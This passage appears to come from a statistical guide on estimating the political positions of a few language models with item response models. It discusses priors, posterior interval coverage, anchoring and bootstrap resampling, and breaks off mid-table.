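This literature offers only limited reassurance for studies of language models, which have many items and only a handful of respondents. König and colleagues call their method suitable for small samples, but they mean small relative to the 500 or more respondents that testers usually recommend for the two-parameter model. *Redefining Item Response Models for Small Samples* (2025) removes respondents' positions from the main calculation to save parameters, and reports good results with "50 to 100 persons and 5 to 10 items".

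The most reassuring result about priors also comes from larger samples. In *Item Parameter Recovery*, DeMars and Satkus (2024) studied samples of up to 1,000 respondents, using a model that gives each item a difficulty, a discrimination and a chance of being guessed correctly. Without priors, they often got extreme and implausible estimates. With 500 respondents or more, a prior on the guessing parameter was enough to prevent this, but with 100 they also needed one on the discriminations. A prior centred on the wrong value biased the estimates, but the overall error in discriminations and difficulties hardly depended on the prior's centre or strength, unless the prior was extremely informative.

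The exception applies here, because whether a prior counts as extremely informative depends on how much data there is. A standard deviation of 1 for β is only mildly informative with 500 answers per item, but in the six-answer example, changing it from 1 to 5 quadrupled the estimate. The finding that priors hardly matter therefore can't be applied to a study with six models, and even the largest sets of language models are mostly near the bottom of the range these simulations cover.

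### Two studies of language models

Researchers who fit item response models to language models already rely on priors, though readers can't always see how much. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, tested 24 models on logical proofs, so their θ measures ability instead of ideology. They note that 24 answers per item make estimates of the discrimination β fragile and that separation is a danger. To address this, they put normal priors on ability, log β and each item's midpoint, and set fixed upper and lower limits on β. They drop unanimous items, then search for the most probable set of parameter values.

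The paper describes the resulting estimates as stable. The calculation is stable, but a narrow enough prior will stabilise any fit, and the ability tables give three decimal places and no intervals. On a task that asks models to fill in hidden parts of a proof, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking solved the same number of problems, but their estimated abilities are 0.613 and 0.624. The gap must come entirely from the item weights, which depend on the priors and the limits on β. On one of the proof-checking tasks, GPT-5 is ahead of Claude by the same 0.011. Refitting with a wider prior would show whether gaps of this size are meaningful.

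The second study, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), concerns ideology directly. Kabir, Esterling and Dong asked a Llama model and a Gemma model 126 political questions under nine conditions each, such as playing a conservative or reading liberal arguments first. They estimated positions with a two-parameter statistical model that allows several dimensions, and checked the method by comparing its estimates for legislators with established scores.

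Their first version relied on priors alone to fix the scale. It recovered one dimension well but did not give a stable second one, because the scale could still rotate. Fixing one liberal and one conservative legislator at −2 and 2 stabilised only the first dimension. They needed a third anchor, at 0 on the first dimension and 2 on the second, before both dimensions matched the established scores. These anchors fix four numbers, but two dimensions require six restrictions, so the priors still supply the other two.

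*Mapping LLM Ideology with Multidimensional IRT*, a web page that accompanies the paper, reports how much the results depended on the prior for the correlation between an item's discriminations on different dimensions, for example whether items that divide people on economics also divide them on social questions. The recovered structure correlated at about 56% with the true one under a flat prior, about 40% under an LKJ(0.1) prior, and about 10% when the discriminations had to be independent. On the first dimension, the model's estimates correlated at 0.98 with the legislators' established scores.

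The three results can fairly be read as showing that a moderate prior did better than two strong ones, and that the choice among them made a more than fivefold difference. The flat prior, which did best, is itself an LKJ prior, because LKJ densities are proportional to the determinant of the correlation matrix raised to the power η − 1, which makes LKJ(1) flat. LKJ(0.1) is a stronger prior, since with two dimensions it puts about three-quarters of its probability on correlations above 0.9 or below −0.9. The page instead explains the flat prior's success by saying that it leaves the correlation to the data.

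The prior on difficulty, α, needs the same scrutiny. Kabir and colleagues give α a normal prior with a scale of 10, which their software, Stan, treats as a standard deviation. This prior implies that a respondent at the centre of the scale would answer about 65% of items the same way at least 99 times out of 100. Votes in a legislature may supply enough data to correct that, but a table with two models under nine conditions supplies much less.

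### Priors drawn from the wording of the items

The text of an item gives some information about it before anyone answers. Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, turn this into a prior for factor analysis, a relative of the two-parameter model in which a "loading" plays the part of β. They worked in four steps:

1. A language model wrote 30 paraphrases of each item, to reduce the effect of stock phrases.
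2. A second model converted the paraphrases into vectors, which gave a measure of how similar any two items are in meaning.
3. The researchers extracted factors from the similarities and lined them up with the questionnaire's intended structure.
4. The result set the centre of each loading's prior, with a standard deviation of 0.15 throughout.

With 50 respondents, a prior based on item wording gave loadings as precise as a conventional analysis would give with 72 respondents in a survey about industrial parks, 70 in a survey of US federal employees and 82 in a test of vocational interests.

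A tight prior makes estimates look precise whether or not it is centred on good values, so Feng and colleagues added two equally tight priors as controls. One centred all the loadings in a questionnaire on the same value, and the other shuffled the centres among the items. The table shows the typical error of the loadings with 50 respondents, measured against an analysis of each full sample.

| Prior on the loadings | Industrial parks | Federal employees | Vocational interests |
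|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.108 | 0.092 | 0.113 |
| Tight, centres shuffled | 0.104 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| Tight, one shared centre | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.094 |
| Tight, centres from wording | 0.094 | 0.080 | 0.090 |

The shared centre alone accounts for 78% to 84% of the improvement over the weak prior. The wording's further contribution is clearly distinguishable from zero only for vocational interests. Even the shuffled priors beat the weak one, so much of the benefit comes from ruling out extreme loadings. A hierarchical prior can rule them out without a language model, and it estimates the centre from the answers.

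The proposal has two further problems when the respondents are language models. First, a prior this tight would overwhelm six answers. If β has a prior centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the six-answer item moves it only to 1.03, so the published discriminations would be little more than one model's reading of the questionnaire. Second, Feng and colleagues take care to separate what the wording suggests from what respondents add, but these sources overlap when the respondents were trained on much the same text as the model that built the prior. Agreement between the prior and the answers is then weak evidence that an item works as intended.

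Item wording is more useful for modest tasks, such as suggesting the expected direction of each item, with a prior wide enough for the models' answers to outweigh it. A researcher who uses wording for more than this should also run the shuffled control. If the six models keep the same positions after the prior centres are shuffled, the wording contributed nothing to those positions.

### A procedure for checking the priors

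The researcher has to choose priors, but she can show which results depend on them by refitting with different priors. With six language models, this takes an afternoon because each fit is small.

**Simulate answers from the prior.** She draws six positions and 60 pairs of β and α from their priors, generates a table of answers, and repeats this a thousand times. Then she compares simple features of the simulated tables with the real one, starting with the number of unanimous items. In the imaginary study 36 of the 60 were unanimous. With the six positions used above, the priors imply the following:

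| Standard deviation of β | Standard deviation of α | Expected unanimous items out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 31.6 | 31.6 | 26 |
| 1 | 5 | 37 |

The first prior makes items far too divisive. The second comes closer, but under it almost every split item would fit the order of the models perfectly. If several of the splits the researcher tallied fit no sensible order, she can reject that prior before fitting anything. The third matches the real count well, but she has now used the data to help choose a prior and should say so. A hierarchical prior does the same thing automatically, provided she leaves the unanimous items in. Those items don't help order the models, but they show how widely α varies, and a program given only the 24 split items will underestimate that spread.

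**Refit under at least three priors.** The set should contain choices that a reasonable critic might have made, not three versions of the same one. A suitable set for the imaginary study would be:

- separate normal priors, with standard deviations of 1 for β and 5 for α;
- separate normal priors with a standard deviation of 5 for β, and a new one for α that again gives about 36 unanimous items;
- a hierarchical prior with exponential priors on both spreads, and an average β that depends on each item's expected direction.

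All three fits need the same anchors or the same standardisation, because otherwise a change of unit will look like a change of position. If a published study used a fixed default, such as a prior variance of 100, a fit with that default is a good fourth.

The analyst reports which positions and orderings change with the prior. For each model, she gives the position under every prior and reports the largest shift next to the width of the model's interval. A shift of 0.1 is harmless if the interval is 1.2 wide, but serious if it is 0.2 wide. For each of the 15 pairs among the six models, she also gives the lowest and highest posterior probability, across the priors, that the first model is to the right of the second. If the probability that F is to the right of A stays between 0.97 and 0.99, the choice of prior makes no practical difference. If the probability for C and D ranges from 0.55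 to 0.93, she should report their order as undecided, even though a reader who saw only the fit that gave 0.93 would think it nearly settled.

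## Compute posterior intervals and test whether they can be trusted

Once the researcher has chosen her priors, she can compute an interval for each of the six models. No formula gives the posterior distribution of the 124 parameters, so a program draws thousands of random values from it and computes the intervals from those draws. This is routine, but checking whether the 95% intervals contain the true values about 95% of the time takes more work, especially with so few respondents.

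### Drawing positions and item parameters in turn

If the researcher knew the positions, she could estimate each item's β and α by regression. If she knew β and α, she could estimate the positions the same way. She knows neither, so the program starts from a guess at one set, uses it to draw the other, and keeps alternating. Jackman (2001), in *Analysis of Roll Call Data via Bayesian Simulation*, used this technique, called a Gibbs sampler, to scale legislators. The version in Clinton and colleagues, for normally distributed errors, goes through four steps:

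1. For each answer, draw the margin by which agreeing beat disagreeing. The margin is βθ − α plus a random error, and it must be positive if the model agreed and negative if it disagreed.
2. For each item, regress the six margins on the six positions. The slope is β and the intercept is −α. Draw both from the range that the regression and the prior allow, instead of taking the best fit.
3. For each model, regress the margins plus α on β across all the items, and draw θ in the same way.
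4. Put the positions back on the chosen scale, save all the values, and return to step 1.

The researcher discards the early rounds, which still depend on the starting guess. The values saved from the remaining rounds are a sample from the joint posterior of all the parameters. The 95% interval for model C is the range that holds the middle 95% of C's saved values.

Step 2 fits a line through only six points, so β can vary widely between rounds, and step 3 carries that variation into the positions.

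Successive rounds resemble each other, so Clinton and colleagues saved only one in every 100 to 1,000, leaving 250 to 1,000 draws. That is rather few for estimating the ends of a 95% interval, since only about six of 250 draws lie beyond each end. A small study has time to generate more draws, since half a million rounds for nine justices and 213 cases took them 15 minutes on a 2004 desktop computer.

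Small studies also need to check whether the sampler has switched between the scale and its mirror image, a check that large studies can usually skip. Clinton and Jackman standardise the positions without fixing a direction, and they find that this causes no trouble with recent Congresses. The data locate the legislators so precisely that the sampler never switches to the mirror image, but it may do so when there are only six models. If F is at 1.4 in half the draws and at −1.4 in the other half, its average position is zero and its interval covers most of the scale. The researcher should therefore apply her rule for left and right to every draw, run the sampler from several different starting values, and compare the results.

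### Why joint intervals are wider

The variance of a model's position in these draws has two parts:

variance of θ = average variance with the items fixed + variance of the fixed-item estimate as the items change.

A fixed-item standard error includes only the first part. To see what the second can add, suppose model C takes the left-wing side on 12 of the 24 split items and the right-wing side on the other 12, every midpoint is at zero, and C's position has a standard normal prior. C's estimated position then depends on which set of 12 items discriminates better.

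| Item parameters | Position of C | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 where C sides with the right, 1 elsewhere | 0.39 | 0.27 | −0.13 to 0.91 |
| β = 2 where C sides with the left, 1 elsewhere | −0.39 | 0.27 | −0.91 to 0.13 |
| Either version, equally likely | 0 | 0.47 | −0.83 to 0.83 |

A program that fixes the item parameters picks one of the first two rows and reports an interval 1.04 wide. Joint draws move between the two versions and give an interval 1.65 wide. Averaging the discriminations first and fixing them all at 1.5 wouldn't solve the problem, because C would land at zero with a standard error of 0.26. (A real posterior has a continuum of versions instead of two, but the arithmetic is the same.)

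NOMINATE's original standard errors also left out the second part. Lewis and Poole (2003) say in *Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in Ideal Point Estimates via the Parametric Bootstrap* that these errors "probably underestimate the true uncertainty". Clinton and Jackman agree, but add that the understatement didn't matter much in most large datasets. With six answers per item, the second part can easily be the larger one, as in the table.

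Joint draws are also the right way to judge the gap between two models. Clinton and colleagues point out that separate standard errors treat the errors in different positions as unrelated. But if the six positions must average zero, a draw that moves one model right has to move others left. If all six are equally uncertain, the correlation between pairs of errors averages −0.2. At that correlation, the standard error of a gap is 1.55 times that of a single position, compared with 1.41 times if the errors were unrelated. The researcher can avoid this calculation by subtracting D's position from C's within each draw and taking the middle 95% of the differences.

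### Anchors and the width of every interval

An anchored model has an interval of zero width. Clinton and colleagues do this by giving Kennedy and Helms priors with almost no variance. Everyone else's position is then measured relative to these two, so the uncertainty about Kennedy is included in the other intervals, and the width of his own interval doesn't mean his position is certain.

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of anchors matters. Take the positions from the earlier example, A = −1.3, B = −1.0, D = −0.3, C = 0.2, E = 1.0 and F = 1.4, and suppose that on some outside scale each has an independent standard error of 0.3. Now fix two of the models, L and R, at these values. If t is how far a model lies along the way from L to R (0 at L, 1 at R), its new standard error is approximately

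0.3 × √(1 + t² + (1 − t)²).

The last row of the table fixes the mean and standard deviation of the six positions instead.

| What sets the scale | A | B | D | C | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and F | 0 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B and E | 0.46 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.47 |
| D and C | 1.12 | 0.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 1.28 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.21 |

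F's standard error can range from 0 to 1.28 depending on which models are used as anchors, even though the information about F stays the same. Two anchors close together are a bad choice because a small error in the distance between them becomes a large error for models further out. The third row understates this error because the gap between D and C is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.42, which is too large for the approximation to hold well.

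Standardising gives the narrowest intervals and makes the positions of the extreme models look the most certain. This is partly an artefact, because when F moves further from the mean, the standard deviation grows, and dividing by it brings F back towards the mean.

The probability that C is to the right of D is safer to report, because changing the origin and unit doesn't change the models' order in any draw, as long as the scale's direction doesn't flip. The probability is then the same in the first, second and fourth rows. In the third row it is 1, because the researcher assumed the order by anchoring both models.

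A researcher can run the simulation once and look at the results on several scales. Bafumi and colleagues use linear transformations to handle a scale that can shift and stretch. If a published table doesn't name the anchors, readers can't compare its interval widths with those of another study.

### What fast approximations gain and risk

Simulation becomes slow with a whole Congress. *Uncertainty-Aware Ideal Point Estimation via Variational EM with Pólya-Gamma Identity* (Seo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the standard Bayesian program took nearly an hour for 400 legislators and 800 bills. Variational methods save time by replacing a difficult distribution with the closest match from a simpler family, but this often makes the standard errors less accurate. Standard errors depend on the curvature of the likelihood, and they grow as its peak gets flatter.

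Seo and colleagues compare two such methods. The older one replaces the likelihood with a simpler function that always lies below it. This lower bound peaks in nearly the right place, so the estimated positions are accurate, but its curvature can be quite different from the likelihood's. The new method rewrites the likelihood exactly by adding random variables, and approximates only the distribution of those variables and the item parameters.

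Across 1,000 simulated sets of votes by 400 legislators on 1,000 bills, the two methods gave almost identical estimated positions, so comparing those estimates alone would give a researcher no reason to prefer either method. For nearly every legislator, however, the older method's 95% intervals contained the true position substantially less than 95% of the time, while the new method's intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

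The new method also has risks, because it assumes independence between quantities that depend on each other, and no theory yet guarantees its results for item response models. Seo and colleagues tested one violation of the independence assumption by putting bills in groups of four and giving every bill in a group the same parameters. They saw no loss of accuracy but caution against generalising from a single setting. Their standard errors were also smaller than those from Bayesian simulation, particularly near the centre of the scale. They attribute this to the positions having a prior in one method but not in the other.

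Their simulations all have at least 395 legislators. The method describes each item's parameters with a normal distribution, which is probably accurate with 400 answers to an item. But when six answers divide the models perfectly, the plausible values of β stretch far to one side, and a normal curve fits them poorly. A study of six models also has little to gain from the approximation, since full simulation takes minutes.

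### Estimators for small chambers

Peress (2009), in *Small Chamber Ideal Point Estimation*, notes that most existing estimators perform well with many voters and many bills, but that some important applications involve small chambers. He developed an estimator for small chambers that avoids the incidental parameters problem, and it improved on conventional estimators in his simulations. He then used it to place Supreme Court justices in several dimensions.

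The incidental parameters problem matters for intervals because it can push estimates off-centre. Halving the width of a well-centred 95% interval cuts its coverage to 67%. An interval of the correct width can do worse than that if the estimate is biased:

| Bias, in standard errors | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 4 | 2% |

Adding items can make coverage worse because of the incidental parameters problem. Quadrupling the number of items roughly halves the standard error, but any bias caused by having too few respondents stays the same size, so it roughly doubles relative to the standard error. Coverage then falls from 83% to 48%, and quadrupling the items again reduces it to 2%.

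An estimator can avoid the problem by averaging over each item's β and α instead of estimating them. Seo and colleagues do this by treating them as draws from a distribution that all the items share. For any proposed set of positions, the ideal calculation works out how probable an item's answers are under every combination of β and α, weights each combination by how common it is, and adds up the results. If g(β, α) is the shared distribution, the likelihood of the positions is

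∏ⱼ ∫∫ [∏ᵢ Pr(yᵢⱼ | θᵢ, β, α)] g(β, α) dβ dα.

The program then searches for the positions, and the shape of g, that make the whole table most probable. If g is a normal distribution, it takes five numbers to describe (two means, two variances and a correlation), and a study of six models has nine free parameters instead of 124. That number stays at nine even if the questionnaire grows to 600 items. New items now help because each one adds evidence about the same nine parameters.

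The case of two models, A and B, with β = 1 shows why averaging over α works. When only one model agrees with an item, the odds that it is A are e^d, where d is the true gap between the models, whatever the item's α. The expected share of these items on which A agrees is therefore still logistic(d) after averaging over α. If d is 1, that share is 0.73, and a program that averages recovers a gap of 1, whereas choosing the best α for each item gave a gap of 2.

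The approach assumes that one distribution describes all the items. If that distribution fits them poorly, the poor fit can introduce a new bias into the estimated positions. A hierarchical prior differs mainly in that it also places a prior on the positions.

### What finite-sample validity means for coverage

Clinton and colleagues argue that Bayesian methods are valid for any number of respondents. Their argument extends to the coverage of posterior intervals, but only on average over the prior.

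By definition, a 95% posterior interval contains the true position with probability 0.95, given the table of answers used to compute it. Suppose we run many studies, each with new positions and item parameters drawn from the prior and answers generated by the two-parameter model. The share of intervals that contain the true position is the average of 0.95 over all the tables that arise, which is 0.95. This result holds for any number of respondents, whether four or 400.

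It promises nothing about any one true position. Suppose a position has a standard normal prior and a researcher measures it once, with a standard error of 1. Bayesian intervals then have the following coverage:

| True position | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 41% |

Positions near zero are common under the prior and positions near 3 are rare, so the intervals' average coverage is still 95%. If the model a researcher is most interested in is an outlier, coverage for that model is much lower.

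The guarantee also fails if the true parameter values don't come from the prior. A prior on β with a variance of 1,000 is therefore risky, because real items are unlikely to discriminate as sharply as it implies.

The tidy six-answer item shows how such a prior could produce overconfidence. Under that prior, the most probable β was 14.2, compared with 1.1 under a prior with a variance of 1. When β is 1.1, a model has to move about 4 units along the scale for its chance of agreeing to rise from 10% to 90%, but only 0.31 units when β is 14.2. With the higher β, each answer seems to locate the model almost exactly, and a few dozen such answers give a very narrow interval around a position that may be wrong.

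Vague priors on the positions and on β can also compound. Clinton and Jackman show that if a program samples positions without fixing their scale and standardises them afterwards, the prior variance of the standardised β is roughly the product of the two prior variances. Two variances of 25 give 625, and two of 1,000 give a million. They recommend a variance of 1 for the positions, which leaves the prior on β as the user intended.

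If Bayesian intervals cover badly in a simulation, the cause may therefore be the prior rather than the Bayesian method. Researchers often choose priors far more moderate than one with a variance of 1,000. Clinton and colleagues usually give item parameters a variance of 25, and *Judges*, an online example that scales nine Supreme Court justices with the same formula, uses priors with scales of 1, 2.5 and 5. But a moderate prior doesn't guarantee a reasonable estimate, since even a variance of 25 put the most probable β of the tidy item at 4.5.

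Clinton and Jackman have a deeper objection to judging methods by coverage. They argue that a legislature's votes are not a random sample from anything, so it is unclear what repeating the study would mean. A Bayesian asks only what to believe given the votes that took place. The objection has some force for a Congress, which happens once, but it is weaker for language models because a researcher can draw new items from a larger pool and give them to the same six models. Even someone who fully accepts the objection needs to know whether a prior leads to confident mistakes in plausible cases.

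### A coverage test for the study at hand

No published simulation will match a study's priors, anchors, and numbers of models and items, so the researcher has to run her own. The test takes a few days at most, and she can do it before collecting any answers.

She keeps N at 6 and J at 60 and picks several plausible sets of true positions: evenly spaced, in two clusters, and with one outlier. She can draw the items' true β and α from normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 for β and 5 for α, which produce about 37 unanimous items out of 60, close to the 36 in her data. Estimates from a larger study of the same questions would be better.

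For each set of positions, the researcher generates 500 tables of answers and analyzes each with exactly the procedure she plans to use, including any rule for dropping unanimous items. At a minute per fit, 500 fits take a little over eight hours on one processor, or about an hour on eight. This is the only step where a variational method might help a small study, but the test would then not check the intervals from full simulation.

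If the program standardises the estimated positions, she must standardise the six true positions in the same way and make sure both scales point in the same direction. Otherwise she will count a difference in units or direction as a failure.

**She should count coverage separately for each model**, because an average can hide one model's failure. If five intervals cover 95% of the time and the sixth never does, the average is 79%, which looks like a mild problem spread over all six. She should also count how often the interval for the gap between each pair of models contains the true gap, since most of her conclusions will be about gaps. With 500 tables, a method whose true coverage is 95% will usually score between 93% and 97%.

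Interval widths are worth recording along with coverage. Six standardised positions can't lie beyond 2.24 in either direction, so an interval from −2.24 to 2.24 has perfect coverage but is useless because it includes every possible position.

She should also run one version in which the positions, β and α are all drawn from the priors she uses for fitting. Average coverage must then be 95%, whatever the number of models. If it isn't, the program has an error or hasn't run long enough, and its other results mean little. Passing this check shows only that the software works, so she still needs the versions with other true values to see how much the intervals depend on the prior being right.

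All of these runs assume that the two-parameter model is correct, so the researcher should run a last set with simulated data that violate it in ways that language models probably do. She can give each language model a fixed quirk on each item, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. If each language model answers each item once, independent quirks do little harm, because they act like extra noise and make every β look about 15% smaller. They are dangerous if she counts repeated queries as new respondents, because the same quirk then appears in every repeat. Quirks that E and F share, as two versions of one language model might, are also dangerous, and she can simulate them by giving both the same draw.

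The researcher's response to poor coverage should depend on its cause. If the estimates centre on the true values but the intervals cover them only 80% of the time, widening the intervals by about 50% brings coverage close to 95%. If the estimates are biased, wider intervals only hide the bias, so she should try a tighter or hierarchical prior, or an estimator that averages over the item parameters, and repeat the test. If coverage is good for evenly spaced models but poor for an outlier, she can publish the intervals alongside the simulated coverage for each case.

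## Check the estimates by resampling items, answers and models

A bootstrap refits the two-parameter model to perhaps 1,000 resampled versions of the real table of answers, whereas a coverage test uses simulated answers. The middle 95% of a language model's estimated positions across the refits gives an interval. The interval's meaning depends on whether the bootstrap resamples items, answers or models.

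| Procedure | What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resample items | The selection of items | The six models and their answers to each item | What would another set of similar items show? |
| Resample repeated answers | Each model's answer to each item | Models, items and wording | What would another run show? |
| Parametric bootstrap | All the answers, simulated from the fitted model | Models, items and the fitted θ, β and α | How large is the error if the fitted model is right? |
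| Resample models | The selection of models | The items | What would another set of similar models show? |

Resampling answers and resampling items can give very different pictures of the uncertainty. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that Mistral Large scored 1.31 points further left on the economic axis in French than in English. The standard deviation of that shift over four runs was 0.32, so their average has a standard error of about 0.16. But resampling the 18 economic items gave a 95% interval for the shift from −3.19 to 0.94. Another run would almost certainly show a leftward shift, but another set of economic items might not.

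The Political Compass items are a fixed set, not a sample from a larger pool, so this interval measures only how much the result depends on those particular items. A researcher who wrote 60 items as examples of a wider set of questions can also treat such an interval as a measure of sampling error.

### Put every refit on the same scale

Each refit can have its own origin, unit and direction. Before comparing refits, the researcher should:

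1. reverse the signs of every θ and β if the refit's positions correlate negatively with the original ones;
2. apply the convention she used for the main results, such as a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one;
3. convert the item parameters to match. If the new positions are a + bθ, the new discrimination is β/b and the new difficulty is α + aβ/b.

An analyst should use all the positions to set the scale's direction, because any single item chosen to set it will be missing from 36% of resamples of 60 items.

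Lewis and Poole show how much standard errors can grow when posterior draws don't share an origin. They examined draws for the US Senate of 1997–98 from a Bayesian program that fixed the scale only through its prior. The whole scale shifted from draw to draw, so the senators' positions moved together, with an average correlation of 0.66. Centring every draw on zero cut the average standard error from 0.07 to 0.04.

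### Resampling items

To resample items, the researcher draws 60 of her 60 items with replacement, keeping the six models' answers to each item together. She refits with the same priors, aligns the result, saves it and repeats the process with a new draw. If she asked each question several times, she keeps the repeated answers with their item. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples in the same way.

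When an item appears twice in a resample, each copy needs its own β and α. If the copies shared them, the program would treat them as one item with 12 answers and estimate a higher discrimination. For the tidy six-answer item with a prior standard deviation of 1, the most probable β would rise from 1.1 to 1.6.

The number of split items varies too, usually between 17 and 31 instead of the original 24. Resampling items shows which conclusions depend on very few of them. If only one item separates D from C, 36% of the resamples will leave it out, and in those the two models give identical answers and get the same position. The bootstrap also has problems with the ranks of nearly tied models. A few items can dominate even a long questionnaire. In *Language Non-Invariance*, five items made up 57% of the total absolute contribution to the Spanish–English differences on the economic axis.

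The resampled answers already contain the random variation of the original run, so adding a separate allowance for response noise to this interval would count it twice. Resampling items doesn't remove the bias from having few respondents, since every item in every resample still has only six answers. In the earlier case where maximum likelihood doubles the gap between two models, it would also double the gap in the resamples.

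### Keep items on one topic together

A language model that gives unusual answers about policing may do so on every item about the police, so four such items contain less information than four on unrelated subjects. Drawing items one at a time ignores this overlap. The researcher should instead sort the items into topics before looking at the answers, draw topics with replacement, and include every item from each topic drawn.

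If each topic has m items and the errors within a topic have a correlation of ρ, a formula from survey sampling implies that the variance of an average grows by a factor of roughly 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With four items per topic and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6, so intervals should be about 26% wider. The effect can be much larger in reading tests with several questions about one passage, for which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports adjusted standard errors up to three times as large as the unadjusted ones.

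Resampling can widen the intervals without changing the models' ranking. In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four language models propose research ideas for 200 small groups of related papers. An AI judge compared each pair of proposals for a group, which gave six comparisons per group. Resampling whole groups instead of single comparisons made the intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the four models kept the same order in all 10,000 resamples.

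That benchmark measured the quality of research ideas, not ideology, and its models were far apart. The smallest gap between neighbouring models was 0.52, while the wider intervals for individual models were about 0.3 across. The same widening could matter for two models whose gap is barely distinguishable from zero.

Resampling by topic also needs a reasonable number of topics. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models learn during training, drew its test sentences from only three or four templates. Its main intervals come from resampling templates and then items within them, but it also gives intervals from resampling items alone, because three or four groups are a weak basis for an interval. With so few topics, a researcher can leave out one at a time and report how far the models' positions move.

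She could also add topics to the statistical model by giving each language model a small, topic-specific shift in its log-odds of agreeing, with a shared prior on the size of the shifts. For simpler test scores with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian interval of this kind over the standard methods.

### Resampling repeated answers

If the researcher asked every question ten times, she can estimate how much another run would change the results. For each model and item, she draws ten answers with replacement from the ten she recorded. She then combines them as in the main analysis, refits the scale and aligns it. If a language model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, its earlier answers may have influenced later ones, so she should resample complete runs.

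The resampling has to match the original procedure. For example, a model might agree with an item seven times out of ten. If the study uses the majority answer, about 5% of resamples of the ten answers reverse it, and another 10% produce a tie. If the study uses one of the ten answers, each draw has a 30% chance of being "disagree".

With only a few repeats per item, the bootstrap underestimates the variation in a model's answers. On average, it recovers half of the true variance with two repeats and three-quarters with four, and with one answer per item it shows no variation. It also shows none when a model agrees four times out of four, although a model with an 80% chance of agreeing would do that 41% of the time. Repeats at temperature zero also lead to underestimates because they are nearly identical.

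More repeats may not improve a study much once response noise is small. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026), which tests cultural values in 20 language models, cites a calculation by Žatuchin. In his fitted model, going from one repeat to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365.

### Simulating answers from the fitted model

The parametric bootstrap doesn't need repeated answers. Lewis and Poole introduced it for NOMINATE because the votes in any row or column of a roll-call table depend on one another, and they saw no obvious way to resample the table directly. Their procedure was:

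1. Fit the statistical model and calculate the probability it gives to each observed vote.
2. Keep each vote with that probability and otherwise reverse it, like flipping a weighted coin.
3. Refit the model to the simulated table and align the result with the original.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

For each legislator, the standard error is

√[Σ(θ* − θ̂)² / (m − 1)],

where θ̂ is the original estimate, θ* is the estimate from one refit and m is the number of refits. Lewis and Poole deliberately measured the spread around the original estimate instead of the refits' average, which makes the errors slightly larger.

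For the US Senate of 1967–68, most bootstrap standard errors of senators' positions on the main dimension were between 0.03 and 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1. NOMINATE's standard errors were about half as large because they were computed with the item parameters held fixed, while the bootstrap re-estimates those parameters in each refit.

With six language models, the method can fail without warning. Lewis and Poole note that as the fitted probabilities approach 1, the simulated votes become copies of the real ones and the estimated errors shrink to zero. Items that divide the models perfectly push the probabilities toward 1. Suppose all 24 split items divide the models as cleanly as the high-incomes item, on which only E and F agree. If the program stops at β = 10, about 41% of the simulated tables will be identical to the original. At β = 20, the figure is 98%, so the researcher would see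 almost no variation. If the true β were 2, an exact copy would almost never occur.

When a vote divides the senators perfectly, the second program that Lewis and Poole tested limits this problem by capping the parameter that corresponds to β. In a study of six models, such a cap could largely determine the width of the intervals.

The simulation can also reveal bias. Lewis and Poole found that the average position over all refits was nearly identical to the original estimate. In the case of two language models with a true gap of 1, the original estimate is 2, and refits to tables simulated from that estimate give an average gap of 4. If the positions are farther apart in the refits than in the original estimate, the original has probably exaggerated the distances too. When the positions have a fixed standard deviation, the researcher should compare the discriminations instead.

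This comparison is more useful for detecting bias than for correcting it. The usual correction subtracts the apparent bias, here 4 − 2 = 2, from the original estimate. That gives a gap of zero, which is as far from the truth as the original estimate was.

### Why the errors for Congress do not carry over

*Measuring Bias and Uncertainty in DW-NOMINATE Ideal Point Estimates* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues, 2009) applied the parametric bootstrap to DW-NOMINATE, a version of NOMINATE that follows members of Congress over time. The standard errors were only 1% to 4% of the range of the scale. Congress supplies far more data than a handful of language models, so these small errors are not evidence that scaling is precise in general. Each vote has around 100 answers in today's Senate and over 400 in the House, and *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors* (Carroll, Lewis and colleagues,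 2015) published scores covering every Congress from 1789 to 2014.

Without a prior on the position, the imaginary study could not reach the same precision with its 24 split items. Its positions run from −1.3 to 1.4, so 4% of the range is about 0.11. Even if the researcher knew every β and α exactly, every β was 2, and all 24 items had their midpoints at the position she was estimating, the standard error would be 1/√24, or about 0.20, which is 7.6% of the range. She would need 86 such items to reach 4% and nearly 1,400 to reach 1%. Uncertainty about β and α would increase the standard error further.

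Charles Goodell, who joined the Senate in September 1968, is a closer comparison. Only 31 of his votes in that Congress were usable, and Lewis and Poole found that his standard errors were noticeably larger than his colleagues'. Even so, the votes of about 100 other senators helped estimate the parameters of the roll calls he voted on. A language model with 24 split items has fewer useful answers than Goodell had votes, and only five other respondents' answers help estimate the item parameters.

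The bootstrap is also less reliable with six respondents. It works well only if the fitted model is close to the truth, and Lewis and Poole could not prove that this holds for roll-call scaling. They relied on simulations in which the estimates were accurate with around 100 legislators.

### Why resampling six models fails

With only a few models, resampling them is a limited way to find out how much the results depend on which ones were included. Drawing six models with replacement from six can produce only 462 different sets, ignoring order, and most of them are poor substitutes for the original set.

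| Distinct models in the resample | Share of resamples |
|---|---|
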